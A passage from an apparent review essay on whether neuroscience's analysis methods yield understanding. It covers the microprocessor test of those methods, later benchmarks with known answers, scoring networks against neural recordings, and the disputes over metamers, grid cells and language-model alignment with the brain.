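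Fairhall, a computational neuroscientist, thinks the way such projects are organised is part of the difficulty. Counting neurons is a safer and easier way to measure progress than counting answered questions. A large consortium also has to settle on its task early so that every laboratory does the same thing, which makes it slow to follow up on surprising results. She proposed shared brain observatories, where a central staff would train the animals and record from them, and outside researchers would choose the tasks and brain areas. The Allen Institute in Seattle had already tried a limited version for research on vision.

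## Do neuroscience's methods work on a machine we already understand?

Researchers usually can't check whether a pattern they find in a brain has anything to do with how the brain works, because nobody knows the right answer. They can make that check when they use the same method on a machine that engineers already understand. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined his fellow biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles at close range and noting which broken parts went with which faults. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a more serious version of this experiment on a computer chip. Standard neuroscience methods gave results that looked much like results from brains, but they did not come close to explaining how the chip computes.

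### The chip and its known explanation

The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. Programmers could use the wiring map and the known behaviour of a transistor to simulate the chip accurately enough to run Atari games.

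Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and noiseless recordings of every transistor, and they could change any transistor they chose. They simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as three behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick.

Computer science undergraduates learn the correct explanation. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals connect the registers (small stores that hold the numbers) to an arithmetic unit. The result goes back to a register or memory, and the processor fetches the next instruction.

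Each part can be explained in terms of smaller parts. The arithmetic unit contains adders for single binary digits. If an adder receives 1, 1 and a carried 1, the total is 3, which is 11 in binary, so it outputs 1 and carries 1. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of the methods would lead someone towards this description.

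### What seven methods found

They started with the wiring, applying their program for sorting neurons into types by location and connections to the part of the chip that contains three registers. It found groups of transistors with different roles. One group stores a value from one clock tick to the next, another mostly turns a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and another controls the registers' access to a shared set of wires. These roles are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a list of types doesn't explain what a register is for.

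For its lesion study, "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

The chip has no transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*, though someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude from these results that it does. Suppose a transistor helps an adder carry from the fourth digit to the fifth. Without it, a game that needs this carry before its first frame will crash, while other games start normally. The list of "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would then depend on which sums each game does first, and would probably change if the experimenters added a fourth game.

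Jonas and Kording drew tuning curves by counting each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike and plotting its spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single clear peak, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game. If a bright stage also uses a particular routine, every transistor active in that routine will appear tuned to bright pixels.

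The correlations looked just as lifelike. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet the number that switched together varied far more than it would if they were independent. Physiologists have found the same combination in neurons, and some take it as a clue to how the cells interact. A simple calculation shows why it isn't much of a clue. If every pair among N units has the same correlation ρ, then:

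variance of the number active = variance if independent × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 64 units and a correlation of only 0.05 between each pair, the variance of their sum is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times what it would be if the units were uncorrelated. Many kinds of circuit could produce such small correlations.

Jonas and Kording also imitated local field potentials, the slow voltages that an electrode picks up from many cells around it, by averaging transistor switching within each of five areas of the chip. Each area had its own rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Neuroscientists often read that pattern in brains as a sign that the network keeps itself near a tipping point between two kinds of activity, but this seems implausible for a processor. The rhythms were by-products of the chip's repeated operations, and their frequencies revealed little about where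 information was going.

Granger causality did somewhat better. It compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from Y's past alone and one from the past of both Y and another signal, X. If adding X improves the prediction, X "Granger-causes" Y. Applied to the five averaged signals, it correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that collects the results of arithmetic) and that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the latest result. But in *Donkey Kong* it wrongly detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers.

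False links can arise when a third signal, Z, reaches X after one step and Y after two. X's past then helps predict Y, although X has no effect on Y. The version that Jonas and Kording used can correct for Z only if Z was recorded.

Finally, Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation, a form of dimensionality reduction. It approximates the table of all transistors' activity over time as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One table contains a few time courses, and the other gives how strongly each transistor follows each of them. They chose six time courses because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One time course closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

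These are real and important signals, so this was the most successful of the seven methods. But Jonas and Kording could name them only because they already had a labelled list. A researcher without the list would have had six unexplained curves, and even someone who guessed that one was a clock wouldn't have learned what the chip does on each tick.

### Was it a fair test?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some in the audience said they'd had the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. In the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a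 processor runs any program on the same hardware.

Jonas and Kording had conceded most of these differences in the paper, but replied that many should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one kind of component, no randomness and far fewer modules than a brain. This answers the point about variability well, but is less convincing about the lesions, because 44% of the transistors were essential to every game and few brains are so fragile. Sejnowski's point about software is also stronger than it first looks. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* because of the program in the game cartridge, which is outside the processor, so no study of the processor alone could find the difference. An animal's skills depend on synapses in its brain, so a lesion that abolishes just one skill is more likely to reveal something about that skill.

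The experiment was also limited. The chip only ran the games' startup, so it passed through a narrow range of states, and Jonas and Kording didn't choose inputs to test a hypothesis. Someone who suspected that the chip adds could write a short program that repeatedly adds two numbers, change one digit at a time and see which transistors change in response. Jonas and Kording mention custom programs as a future possibility, but say neuroscientists can't yet do the equivalent with an animal. That's true of whole behaviours, but Hodgkin and Huxley isolated a single process when they clamped an axon's voltage and replaced the sodium outside it. The study didn't test that style of research. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a better theory would also have helped, since a researcher who expects a processor to contain adders can look for them.

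Newer methods might also do better. Jonas and Kording described their tools as classic and their use of them as naive, and Medical Xpress' *Classic video game system used to improve understanding of the brain* (2017) notes that they did not try every existing method. In slides for the talk *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Kording went through the methods and suggested fixes.

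| Method | Problem | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | A game uses many operations at once | Run targeted instructions and choose interventions with few effects |
| Tuning curves | The analyst doesn't know what the instructions are | Run many programs and relate instructions to activity |
| Correlations, field potentials and Granger causality | Not stated | "No idea!" |
| Matrix factorisation | Too few different states | Record far more states and use nonlinear methods |
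| Clustering the wiring | The network is too complicated for one layer of types | Look for a hierarchy of structures |

Most of these repairs need a better experiment or a better idea of what to look for. Only the repair for matrix factorisation needs far more data, and that data would have to come from new kinds of activity rather than longer recordings of the same three games.

Unlimited data and these methods, used this way, were not enough to explain this chip, which is a counterexample to the belief that enough data and standard analysis will lead to understanding by themselves. The study doesn't show that no method could explain the chip, or that large datasets are useless. Jonas told Science News that large datasets are not useless, and he and Kording needed the wiring map to run the study.

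### Later tests with known answers

Jonas and Kording judged their results without a numerical score. Wang and Kording (2022) used one when they studied the same chip in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They disturbed each transistor that behaved differently from the others and recorded which of the rest changed within half a clock cycle. This gave them a list of true causes and effects, and they tested whether various methods could recover it from recordings of the undisturbed chip.

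In one stretch of *Donkey Kong*, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, so a method can look accurate and still be misleading. Suppose it flags 1,000 pairs, including 270 of the 300 causal ones. It has found 90% of the causal pairs and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others, but 73% of the pairs it flagged are not causal. Wang and Kording therefore emphasised average precision, a score that heavily penalises false positives. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.01 here.

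Correlation, mutual information and Granger causality each averaged 0.13. An artificial network trained on known causes in one half of the chip scored 0.48 on the other half. It also scored 0.44 on *Pitfall* and 0.49 on *Space Invaders*, although it was trained only on *Donkey Kong*. On simulated brain scans, a network trained the same way scored around 0.9 in most cases, while the standard methods stayed below 0.5. The network did worse on simulations that behaved very differently from those it was trained on, which could be a serious problem for anyone who wants to train on a simulation and then analyse a brain.

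The disturbances also showed that a transistor's connections are a poor guide to its influence. Disturbing one transistor changed nothing else at the time, even though it was connected to others. Disturbing another affected many transistors at one moment but only a few at an earlier one. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) includes the simulated chip running *Donkey Kong* among datasets that statisticians can use to test methods for inferring causes.

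Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are a better test of neuroscience's methods than a processor is. Their units are more like neurons than transistors are, and they learn their tasks instead of following an engineer's design. Lindsay also considers it an advantage that nobody knows a trained network's algorithm beforehand. Analysts who know the answer can steer towards it without noticing, as they might when they match six curves to 25 labelled signals.

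She proposes instead that each tool produce a prediction that an intervention can test. Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in noisy images, and a method separates its activity into patterns that reflect the digit and patterns that reflect the noise. If the separation is right, deleting the noise patterns should improve recognition. She would grade each tool by whether it finds nothing interpretable, gives only a vague intuition, suggests a specific experiment, or suggests one that succeeds.

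Lindsay had not run the tests she proposed, but she cites some earlier results. Several studies of artificial networks found that sharply tuned units matter much less to performance than neuroscientists' interest in tuning would suggest, and that networks with more of them sometimes perform worse. Another study found that a popular method, which compares networks by looking at which inputs each treats as similar, picks up differences unrelated to what the networks do. Analysing how activity changed over time gave more consistent results. Some methods don't suit this kind of test. Most artificial networks have no field potentials or natural noise, for example, so they can't be used to test whether rhythms are informative.

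*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether two common methods could identify known image-recognition networks used as stand-ins for a brain. One method uses a candidate network to predict the responses of each unit in the stand-in. The other, centred kernel alignment, compares the two networks' overall patterns of similarity between images. The candidates included a network with the same architecture as the stand-in, usually trained from a different random initialization.

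Kernel alignment identified the right design every time, though sometimes by a small margin. Prediction identified the right design for most layers, but it matched parts of one network to a design with feedback connections, which the network didn't have. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might have taken it as evidence of feedback.

Han and colleagues then removed the exact design from the candidates and asked more broadly whether the hidden network uses convolution, which applies the same small filters all over an image, or attention, which lets each part of an image draw on any other part. For many layers, neither method could reliably distinguish the two. This test is closer to the situation of neuroscientists, who can't expect to have an exact copy of the brain among their models.

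The most lifelike test so far uses a simulated larval zebrafish that turns and swims to follow moving stripes. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, 2026) recorded all 36 units of its visual and steering circuit and had an AI system write and improve hundreds of candidate models. The best model predicted activity far more accurately than standard forecasting methods when the stripes moved in familiar ways, but did badly with a new combination of movements. It lacked most of the connections from one group of cells to the next, and instead had connections within the second group that don't exist in the simulated circuit.

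The researchers ran the search again with a wiring diagram that showed which connections existed but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory. The best model now did much better on the new stimulus. It also recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition, and its error in estimating the effects between units was more than 30 times smaller. This agrees with the studies of real worms in which a wiring diagram became useful once researchers combined it with recordings. But Lueckmann and colleagues had noiseless recordings of every unit, and they gave the search information about how the circuit's layers were organised and what its inputs did.

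Ranking models by predictive accuracy can also rule out the correct one. When the true circuit was tested without the fish's visual input, its predictions were worse than assuming that activity would stay at its recent average.

The methods that passed these later tests all started with part of the answer. The candidates for kernel alignment included the right design, Wang and Kording's network was trained on known causes, and the zebrafish models included the wiring. None of the tests required a method to discover something as basic as the processor's cycle of fetching and decoding instructions.

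## Does predicting neural responses amount to understanding them?

Researchers can train an artificial network to do something that an animal does, such as recognising objects, and then check how well its units predict the responses of the animal's neurons. A close match is informative because these task-optimized networks learn their task without any neural data. They predict responses in the higher visual areas far better than earlier models did. But prediction alone is weak evidence of how a brain works, because very different networks can predict equally well, and some high scores come from uninteresting features of the experiment. A model is a more convincing explanation when it correctly predicts what happens after researchers change something.

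### How to score a model

Suppose a monkey sees 1,000 photographs while researchers record one neuron's average response to each. The researchers feed the same photographs to a trained network and note the activation of every unit in one layer. They then use 900 of the photographs to find the weighted sum of units that best matches the neuron:

predicted response = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Here the u's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. If b is 10 and only two units have nonzero weights, 4 and −2, then a photograph that activates those units at 3 and 1 gives a prediction of 10 + 12 − 2, or 20 spikes a second. A layer often has more units than there are photographs, so the sum could fit all 900 perfectly and still predict the responses to new photographs badly. Researchers usually discourage this by penalising large weights, and they judge the model only on the 100 photographs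 they left out.

The raw score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to those 100. Even a perfect model wouldn't reach 1, because responses vary between repeats. Suppose the neuron's true average response varies between photographs with a variance of 64, and its response to any one photograph varies between repeats with a variance of 144. Averaging four repeats cuts the noise variance to 36, so the measurements have a total variance of 100, of which 64 comes from true differences between photographs. A model that predicted every true average exactly would correlate with the measurements at √0.64, or 0.8, which is called the noise ceiling. If the network's raw score is 0.6, its normalised score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

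Some researchers instead report the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation. By this measure, the same network explains 36% of all the variance and 56% of the explainable variance.

Researchers fit the weights separately for each neuron. A good score therefore means that the layer contains the information needed to predict that neuron, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, even if no single unit behaves like the neuron.

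### From objects to language

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) made the method prominent with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They studied the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Physiologists already had good models of many V1 cells, but their attempts to model IT cells had mostly failed. The team recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' IT cortex while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images of faces, chairs, boats and other objects, shown at many sizes and angles and on unrelated backgrounds.

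They then tested thousands of small networks on the same images. Networks that were better at sorting the objects into categories also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 for networks with random settings and 0.78 for networks that a search had optimised for sorting. The best sorters predicted the neurons as well as networks that the team had selected for predicting them.

Yamins and colleagues next built a larger, four-layer network, choosing its design by how well it recognised a different set of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers predicted V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. A hypothetical model that always identified the right category predicted IT significantly worse than the network did, so IT must represent more than categories, and being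 good at the task isn't enough to produce a match.

In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, James DiCarlo and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a public ranking called Brain-Score. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes some of its tests. For V4 and IT, a program fits the weights on 90% of 2,560 images, predicts responses to the rest, and repeats this ten times. Another test checks whether a network confuses the same objects that primates do.

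In 2021, Schrimpf and other colleagues extended the method to language. They scored 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. GPT2-XL, trained to predict the next word, did best and reached the noise ceiling in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, so the group suggested that the brain's language system might be optimised for next-word prediction too. Networks with random weights also did surprisingly well, which seemed to suggest that their architecture was already brain-like.

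### Do bigger and better networks still help?

Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 image classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data. They fitted one curve to the average score for the four visual areas and another to the score for behaviour. The table shows values from those curves.

| Operations used in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
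| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Limit of the curve | 0.48 | 1.00 |

If the curves hold, larger networks will keep making more humanlike mistakes while barely improving as models of neurons. The limit of 0.48 resembles Yamins and colleagues' 48.5%, but it is a correlation, equivalent to about 23% of the explainable variance. Scores from different protocols are also hard to compare. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports median noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT from a single image classifier.

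*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the analysis to eight datasets, including fMRI and recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic fields from outside the head. Scores levelled off for every type of recording. More accurate classifiers still had higher average scores, but the differences among the most accurate ones were small. Drew Linsley and colleagues had reported in 2023 that the most accurate classifiers were becoming worse at predicting IT, so whether greater accuracy improves predictions of neural responses may depend on which networks and brain areas researchers include.

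Training a network further on neural data helped slightly, raising one network's average score from 0.529 to 0.535, but it lowered that network's accuracy at classifying images from 78.3% to 76.9%. The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the weights between the network and the brain. Because an unchanged network scores higher when researchers have more data to fit, the score does not measure only how brain-like the network is.

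### Training on the neurons themselves

Researchers can also train a network directly on neural recordings instead of on a task. A neural foundation model is a large network trained on recordings from many animals. Researchers can then adapt it to a new animal with little extra data. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built one for the mouse visual cortex. They trained its core on about 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice as they watched natural videos.

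For each new mouse, they froze the core and fitted only the links from the core to each neuron and the parts that handle the animal's viewpoint, running and pupil size. With less than 30 minutes of video per mouse, the median normalised correlation rose above 0.65. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour to do the same.

The more demanding test used stimuli that were absent from all the training data, including drifting striped patches, flashing dots and moving noise. After 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, the model predicted responses to the striped patches with a median score above 0.55. Wang and colleagues also ran classic tuning experiments on the model and compared the results with those from living mice. Among the 11% of neurons with the sharpest tuning, the preferred angle in the model was typically within 4 degrees of the real one. This is useful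 to experimenters, who can try thousands of stimuli on the model, even after they have sliced the mouse's brain to map its wiring.

The model's success with new stimuli makes it unlikely that it merely exploits quirks of natural video, but it could still produce the right outputs differently from a mouse. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* by examining the model's internal units as a physiologist would examine neurons. Its early layers contained groups of units that stayed highly active whatever the stimulus, which the retina doesn't have. The part with feedback loops looked most like a brain. The stage that links the core to individual neurons relied on many specialised units, which fell into groups with nearly identical responses, whereas real cells of the same type vary more. Bertram and colleagues call the model only a "partial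 digital twin".

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to build foundation models of the human brain. The plan consists of ten experimental campaigns, each covering different mental functions. In the first, people watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Researchers record their brain activity with a powerful fMRI scanner, which can locate it to within millimetres, and separately with wearable magnetic sensors, which can time it to within milliseconds. They hope that a model required to match both sets of recordings, along with people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either method can alone.

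The Stanford project has clearer tests than the Human Brain Project did, at least of prediction. Its researchers plan to try the model on new conditions and other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models. They also want to extract "fundamental principles of neural circuit connectivity and function", but none of the listed tests would show whether they had found any.

### The case that these networks are explanations

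In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) argue that the theory of a neural network consists of its objective (what it learns to do), its architecture (how its parts connect) and its learning rule (how experience changes its weights). Researchers can describe these briefly even when the network has millions of weights. There may be no short description of what each neuron in a large circuit does, just as there is none for each unit in an artificial network. In their view, the tuning of individual units follows from the objective, architecture and learning rule.

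If this works, it satisfies even a strict definition of theory, because three short statements would account for thousands of tuning curves. Efficient coding has the same form, since it predicts what neurons should do from an objective. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a more recent example, a network trained only to predict the next moment of its visual input. The network developed responses like those of the two main types of cell in V1, and some units later in the hierarchy became sensitive to the overall motion of a pattern, as cells in area MT are. It also matched visual neurons better than several networks trained on other objectives did.

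In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) treat artificial networks as a language for stating hypotheses about brains. They argue that one network's failure refutes only that network, and that the programme as a whole should be judged by whether it keeps producing new predictions that succeed.

It is hard to tell which of the three ingredients produces the match. Gokce and colleagues found that different architectures' scores vary a lot with little training data but converge as the data grows. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* likewise found that networks of many designs predicted responses in human visual areas equally well after training and fitting. If all the designs do equally well, the scores support only the features they share, namely several layers of filters that each take input from a small part of the previous layer.

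Researchers can learn more by changing one feature of a network at a time. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* kept the architecture the same and varied the training task. In most of the networks, V4 matched a later layer than V1 did, consistent with their order in the brain. But both areas matched the same layer when the network was trained to solve jigsaws or find edges, or wasn't trained at all. Reproducing the order of the areas therefore depends partly on what the network has learned to do, not only on having many layers.

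### Shape, texture and the limits of photographs

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that benchmarks like Brain-Score do not test the important hypotheses. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape is usually correlated with its texture, colour and background. A network that relies on texture may therefore predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. To find out which property each relies on, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other constant.

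In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image classifiers on pictures that gave one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Bowers and colleagues review many other psychological experiments in which networks that predict neural responses well respond differently from people.

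DiCarlo, Yamins and several colleagues replied that these models are still the only ones that can make a prediction for any image. They proposed adding the psychologists' experiments to a shared set of benchmarks, so that modellers would have to deal with them. Models have improved on this particular failure, and in 2023 a Google network with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time. But by proposing to add the experiments, DiCarlo and his colleagues conceded much of what Bowers wanted, because controlled experiments can test what an average over photographs can't.

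*Only Brains Align with Brains* gives another reason to distrust averages. If a layer of a network resembles the visual area V4, it should resemble other brain areas to the same degree that V4 does. These patterns of similarity are very stable across people, but even top-ranked networks often fail to reproduce them. Two networks with the same score for an area can differ sharply on this test. The paper suggests that ordinary scores may be enough for a model used as a tool, but that a model of how the visual cortex computes should meet stricter criteria.

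### Metamers

A network can also fail by ignoring the wrong differences between images. Recognising a cat from any angle requires ignoring many of them, and a good model should ignore the same ones that people do. Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but has the same effect on the system.

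If a unit simply adds up the brightness of two pixels, brightnesses of 3 and 5 affect it the same way as 7 and 1. To find metamers for a whole layer, Feather and colleagues started with noise and adjusted it in small steps until the layer's activations matched those for a natural image. They then asked people what the resulting image showed. They did the same for sounds, using networks that recognise speech.

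People could usually recognise metamers from the early layers easily, but those from late layers were often completely unrecognisable, although the network responded to them as it did to the original. Other networks also tended to fail to recognise the late-layer metamers, so each network ignores some differences that its task doesn't require it to ignore. The recognisability of a network's metamers had little to do with its scores on the usual comparisons with brains.

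This exposes a weakness in scoring models on natural images, which never include an unrecognisable blur that a network would classify as a cat. Defenders of the neuroconnectionist programme can reply that modellers used the models themselves to find the failure and have begun to reduce it. Feather and colleagues showed that training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images makes their metamers easier for people to recognise. The gap remained, but researchers can now measure it and try to narrow it.

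### The grid-cell dispute

Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, seemed to be a strong case for explaining neurons' responses by the task they perform. In 2018 two groups trained networks to track their position from their own movements, and some units developed grid-like patterns. Neither group had trained its networks to produce grids, so the patterns seemed to follow from the task.

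Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grid cells. The design of the output mattered most. Grids appeared when the network had to report its position through artificial place cells, which each respond to one location, and when those cells' responses had a particular width and a ring of inhibition around the preferred location. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that choices made with grid cells already in mind had produced the result.

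Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022). Their 2019 mathematical theory gave conditions under which a trained network should form grids. They argued that their theory predicted the failures, because the networks without grids did not meet those conditions.

This is a good answer for the mathematical theory, but it means dropping the simpler claim that a need to track position is enough to produce grid cells. It also makes the theory depend on whether real place cells provide signals with the required shape, which physiologists can investigate. Identifying that question took both an analysis of why grids form and many networks that didn't form them, since the training runs alone would not have revealed it.

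### What do language models predict in the brain?

The objection to the language scores is more basic, because it concerns what the models were predicting. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the three datasets that Schrimpf's group had used. Idan Blank co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 study.

In the main dataset, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, with one scan per sentence. Scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Schrimpf's group had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so a model might be fitted to the first and third sentences of a passage and tested on the second. It could then do well by predicting that the second scan would resemble the other two.

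Feghhi and colleagues showed this with a model that contained no information about language. It gave each passage a separate code that changed smoothly from one sentence to the next. With random splits, this model predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL. When they tested the models on whole passages left out of the fitting, GPT2-XL explained only about 3% of the variance, before any correction for noise.

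They then tried to account for that remainder with simple features. Suppose GPT2-XL explains 3.0% of the variance, the simple features explain 2.5% and the two together explain 3.1%. GPT2-XL adds 0.6 points to the simple features, so they account for 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 80%, of what it explains. In the real data, the sentence's length, its position in the passage and a fixed, context-independent code for each word together accounted for 81% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 90% in the other. Length and position alone accounted for practically everything that GPT2-XL with random weights could predict, so its success was not evidence that the architecture is brain-like.

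A later paper from the same group, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that the link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain responses was no longer robust in these datasets once the train-test splits were corrected.

Samuel Nastase, who also studies language in the brain, reviewed a draft of that paper in *Open reviews* (2025). He accepted the criticism of the 2021 results but warned readers against applying it to the whole field. He noted that many laboratories already tested their models on separate stretches of text or new stories. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores had also appeared in larger datasets, including one with fMRI from 100 people, while the datasets in dispute were small and unusual. His reply is strong, and it means that Feghhi and colleagues refuted a particular body of evidence rather than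 every claim of similarity between models and brains. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, adds that the correlations survive when researchers greatly reduce the number of features or measure similarity in other ways.

It is less clear what the similarity means. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the layers that predicted this activity best were not the ones the next-word theory would suggest. The results fit a simpler possibility, that models and brains both represent what words mean.

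Another argument that the brain predicts the next word was that features of a word predict brain activity just before the person hears it. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, showed that this could happen without any prediction in the brain. Neighbouring words depend on each other, as in "Statue of Liberty", an example from the commentary *Language Models*. A researcher could therefore guess "Liberty" from the activity of a brain that is responding only to "Statue".

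*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied the strictest test so far. Each model had to beat random features, shuffled words and other controls, and to reproduce the relationships between brain areas. None of the 146 comparisons passed. Brain recordings from two sessions with the same person did match each other on part of the test, so it wasn't impossible to pass. But that check worked in only one of the two datasets where Jia tried it, and some of the comparisons used very few recordings. The result justifies demanding better controls, but it is too limited to show that language models have nothing in common with the brain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) had claimed only "at least some correspondence", which is still plausible.

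### Predictions that survive an intervention

An example in The Transmitter's *Trading places* helps show what these models lack. The Parkinson's drug levodopa can also cause headaches, so a program might learn to use headaches to predict which patients taking it will improve. If a doctor treats the headaches with a painkiller, the patients should improve just as much, but the program's predictions will fail. A prediction based on the drug's effect on dopamine would still work.

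On this view, a causal explanation is a prediction that stays correct when someone intervenes. If a model is trained only on observations of a brain's responses, its accuracy doesn't show which of its predictions would hold under intervention. The essay therefore concludes that neither Brain-Score nor foundation models can replace explanation by themselves. Even when predictions hold under some interventions, researchers also have to measure and manipulate the parts of the system to find a mechanism.

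Some experiments use a predictive model to design the images an animal sees. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* points out that researchers need the right image to discover what a higher visual area prefers, which makes it hard to find the best image for a neuron there by guesswork. With a model, they can start from noise, repeatedly adjust the image to increase the predicted response, and then show the result to the animal.

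Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo did this for V4 in monkeys in 2019. Their synthetic images typically drove the neurons about 40% harder than the best natural images they had tested. They also tried to make images that excited one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded. The same year, Edgar Walker and colleagues designed images for individual neurons in mouse V1. Many of these images had corners and checkerboard patterns instead of the simple stripes textbooks would suggest, and they excited the neurons more than striped patches did.

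These experiments meet part of the standard. The researchers used synthetic images that don't occur in nature, so models that relied on shape and texture going together in photographs would probably have failed. The experiments therefore give good evidence about what the neurons respond to, much better than a score on more photographs would. Metamers also test models by changing the image, and most networks fail that test.

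But nobody changed anything inside the brain. A network without feedback might predict the right image for a V4 neuron even if the real neuron depends on feedback from IT. Testing the mechanism would require the model to predict what happens when researchers silence that feedback. The simulation of the fly's taste circuit passed this kind of test, which was possible because its units stood for identified neurons that researchers could switch off in a living fly. The units of a typical image network match neurons only through a fitted sum, so it isn't clear which cells to silence to imitate the removal of a unit.

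The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* argues that artificial networks can still help explain brains if researchers perturb them instead of only comparing them with recordings. Schrimpf and others have begun to make this practical by arranging a network's units on a simulated sheet of cortex, where neighbouring units respond similarly. Stimulating or silencing a patch of the model can then simulate doing the same to a patch of IT cortex, and the model predicts which objects a monkey will confuse.

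## Is neuroscience held back by a lack of data or a lack of concepts?

Neuroscientists disagree about why they have so few good theories. Some think they lack the right data, especially on networks of neurons. Others think more data won't help much until someone has a better idea of what to look for. Still others suspect that brains have no simple theory, and that models which predict well are the best anyone can hope for. The evidence so far favours different answers for different problems. For example, finding out how a worm's neurons affect each other mainly requires measurements. Choice signals have been found all over the mouse brain, and explaining them mainly requires a hypothesis about what they do.

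### The case for more data

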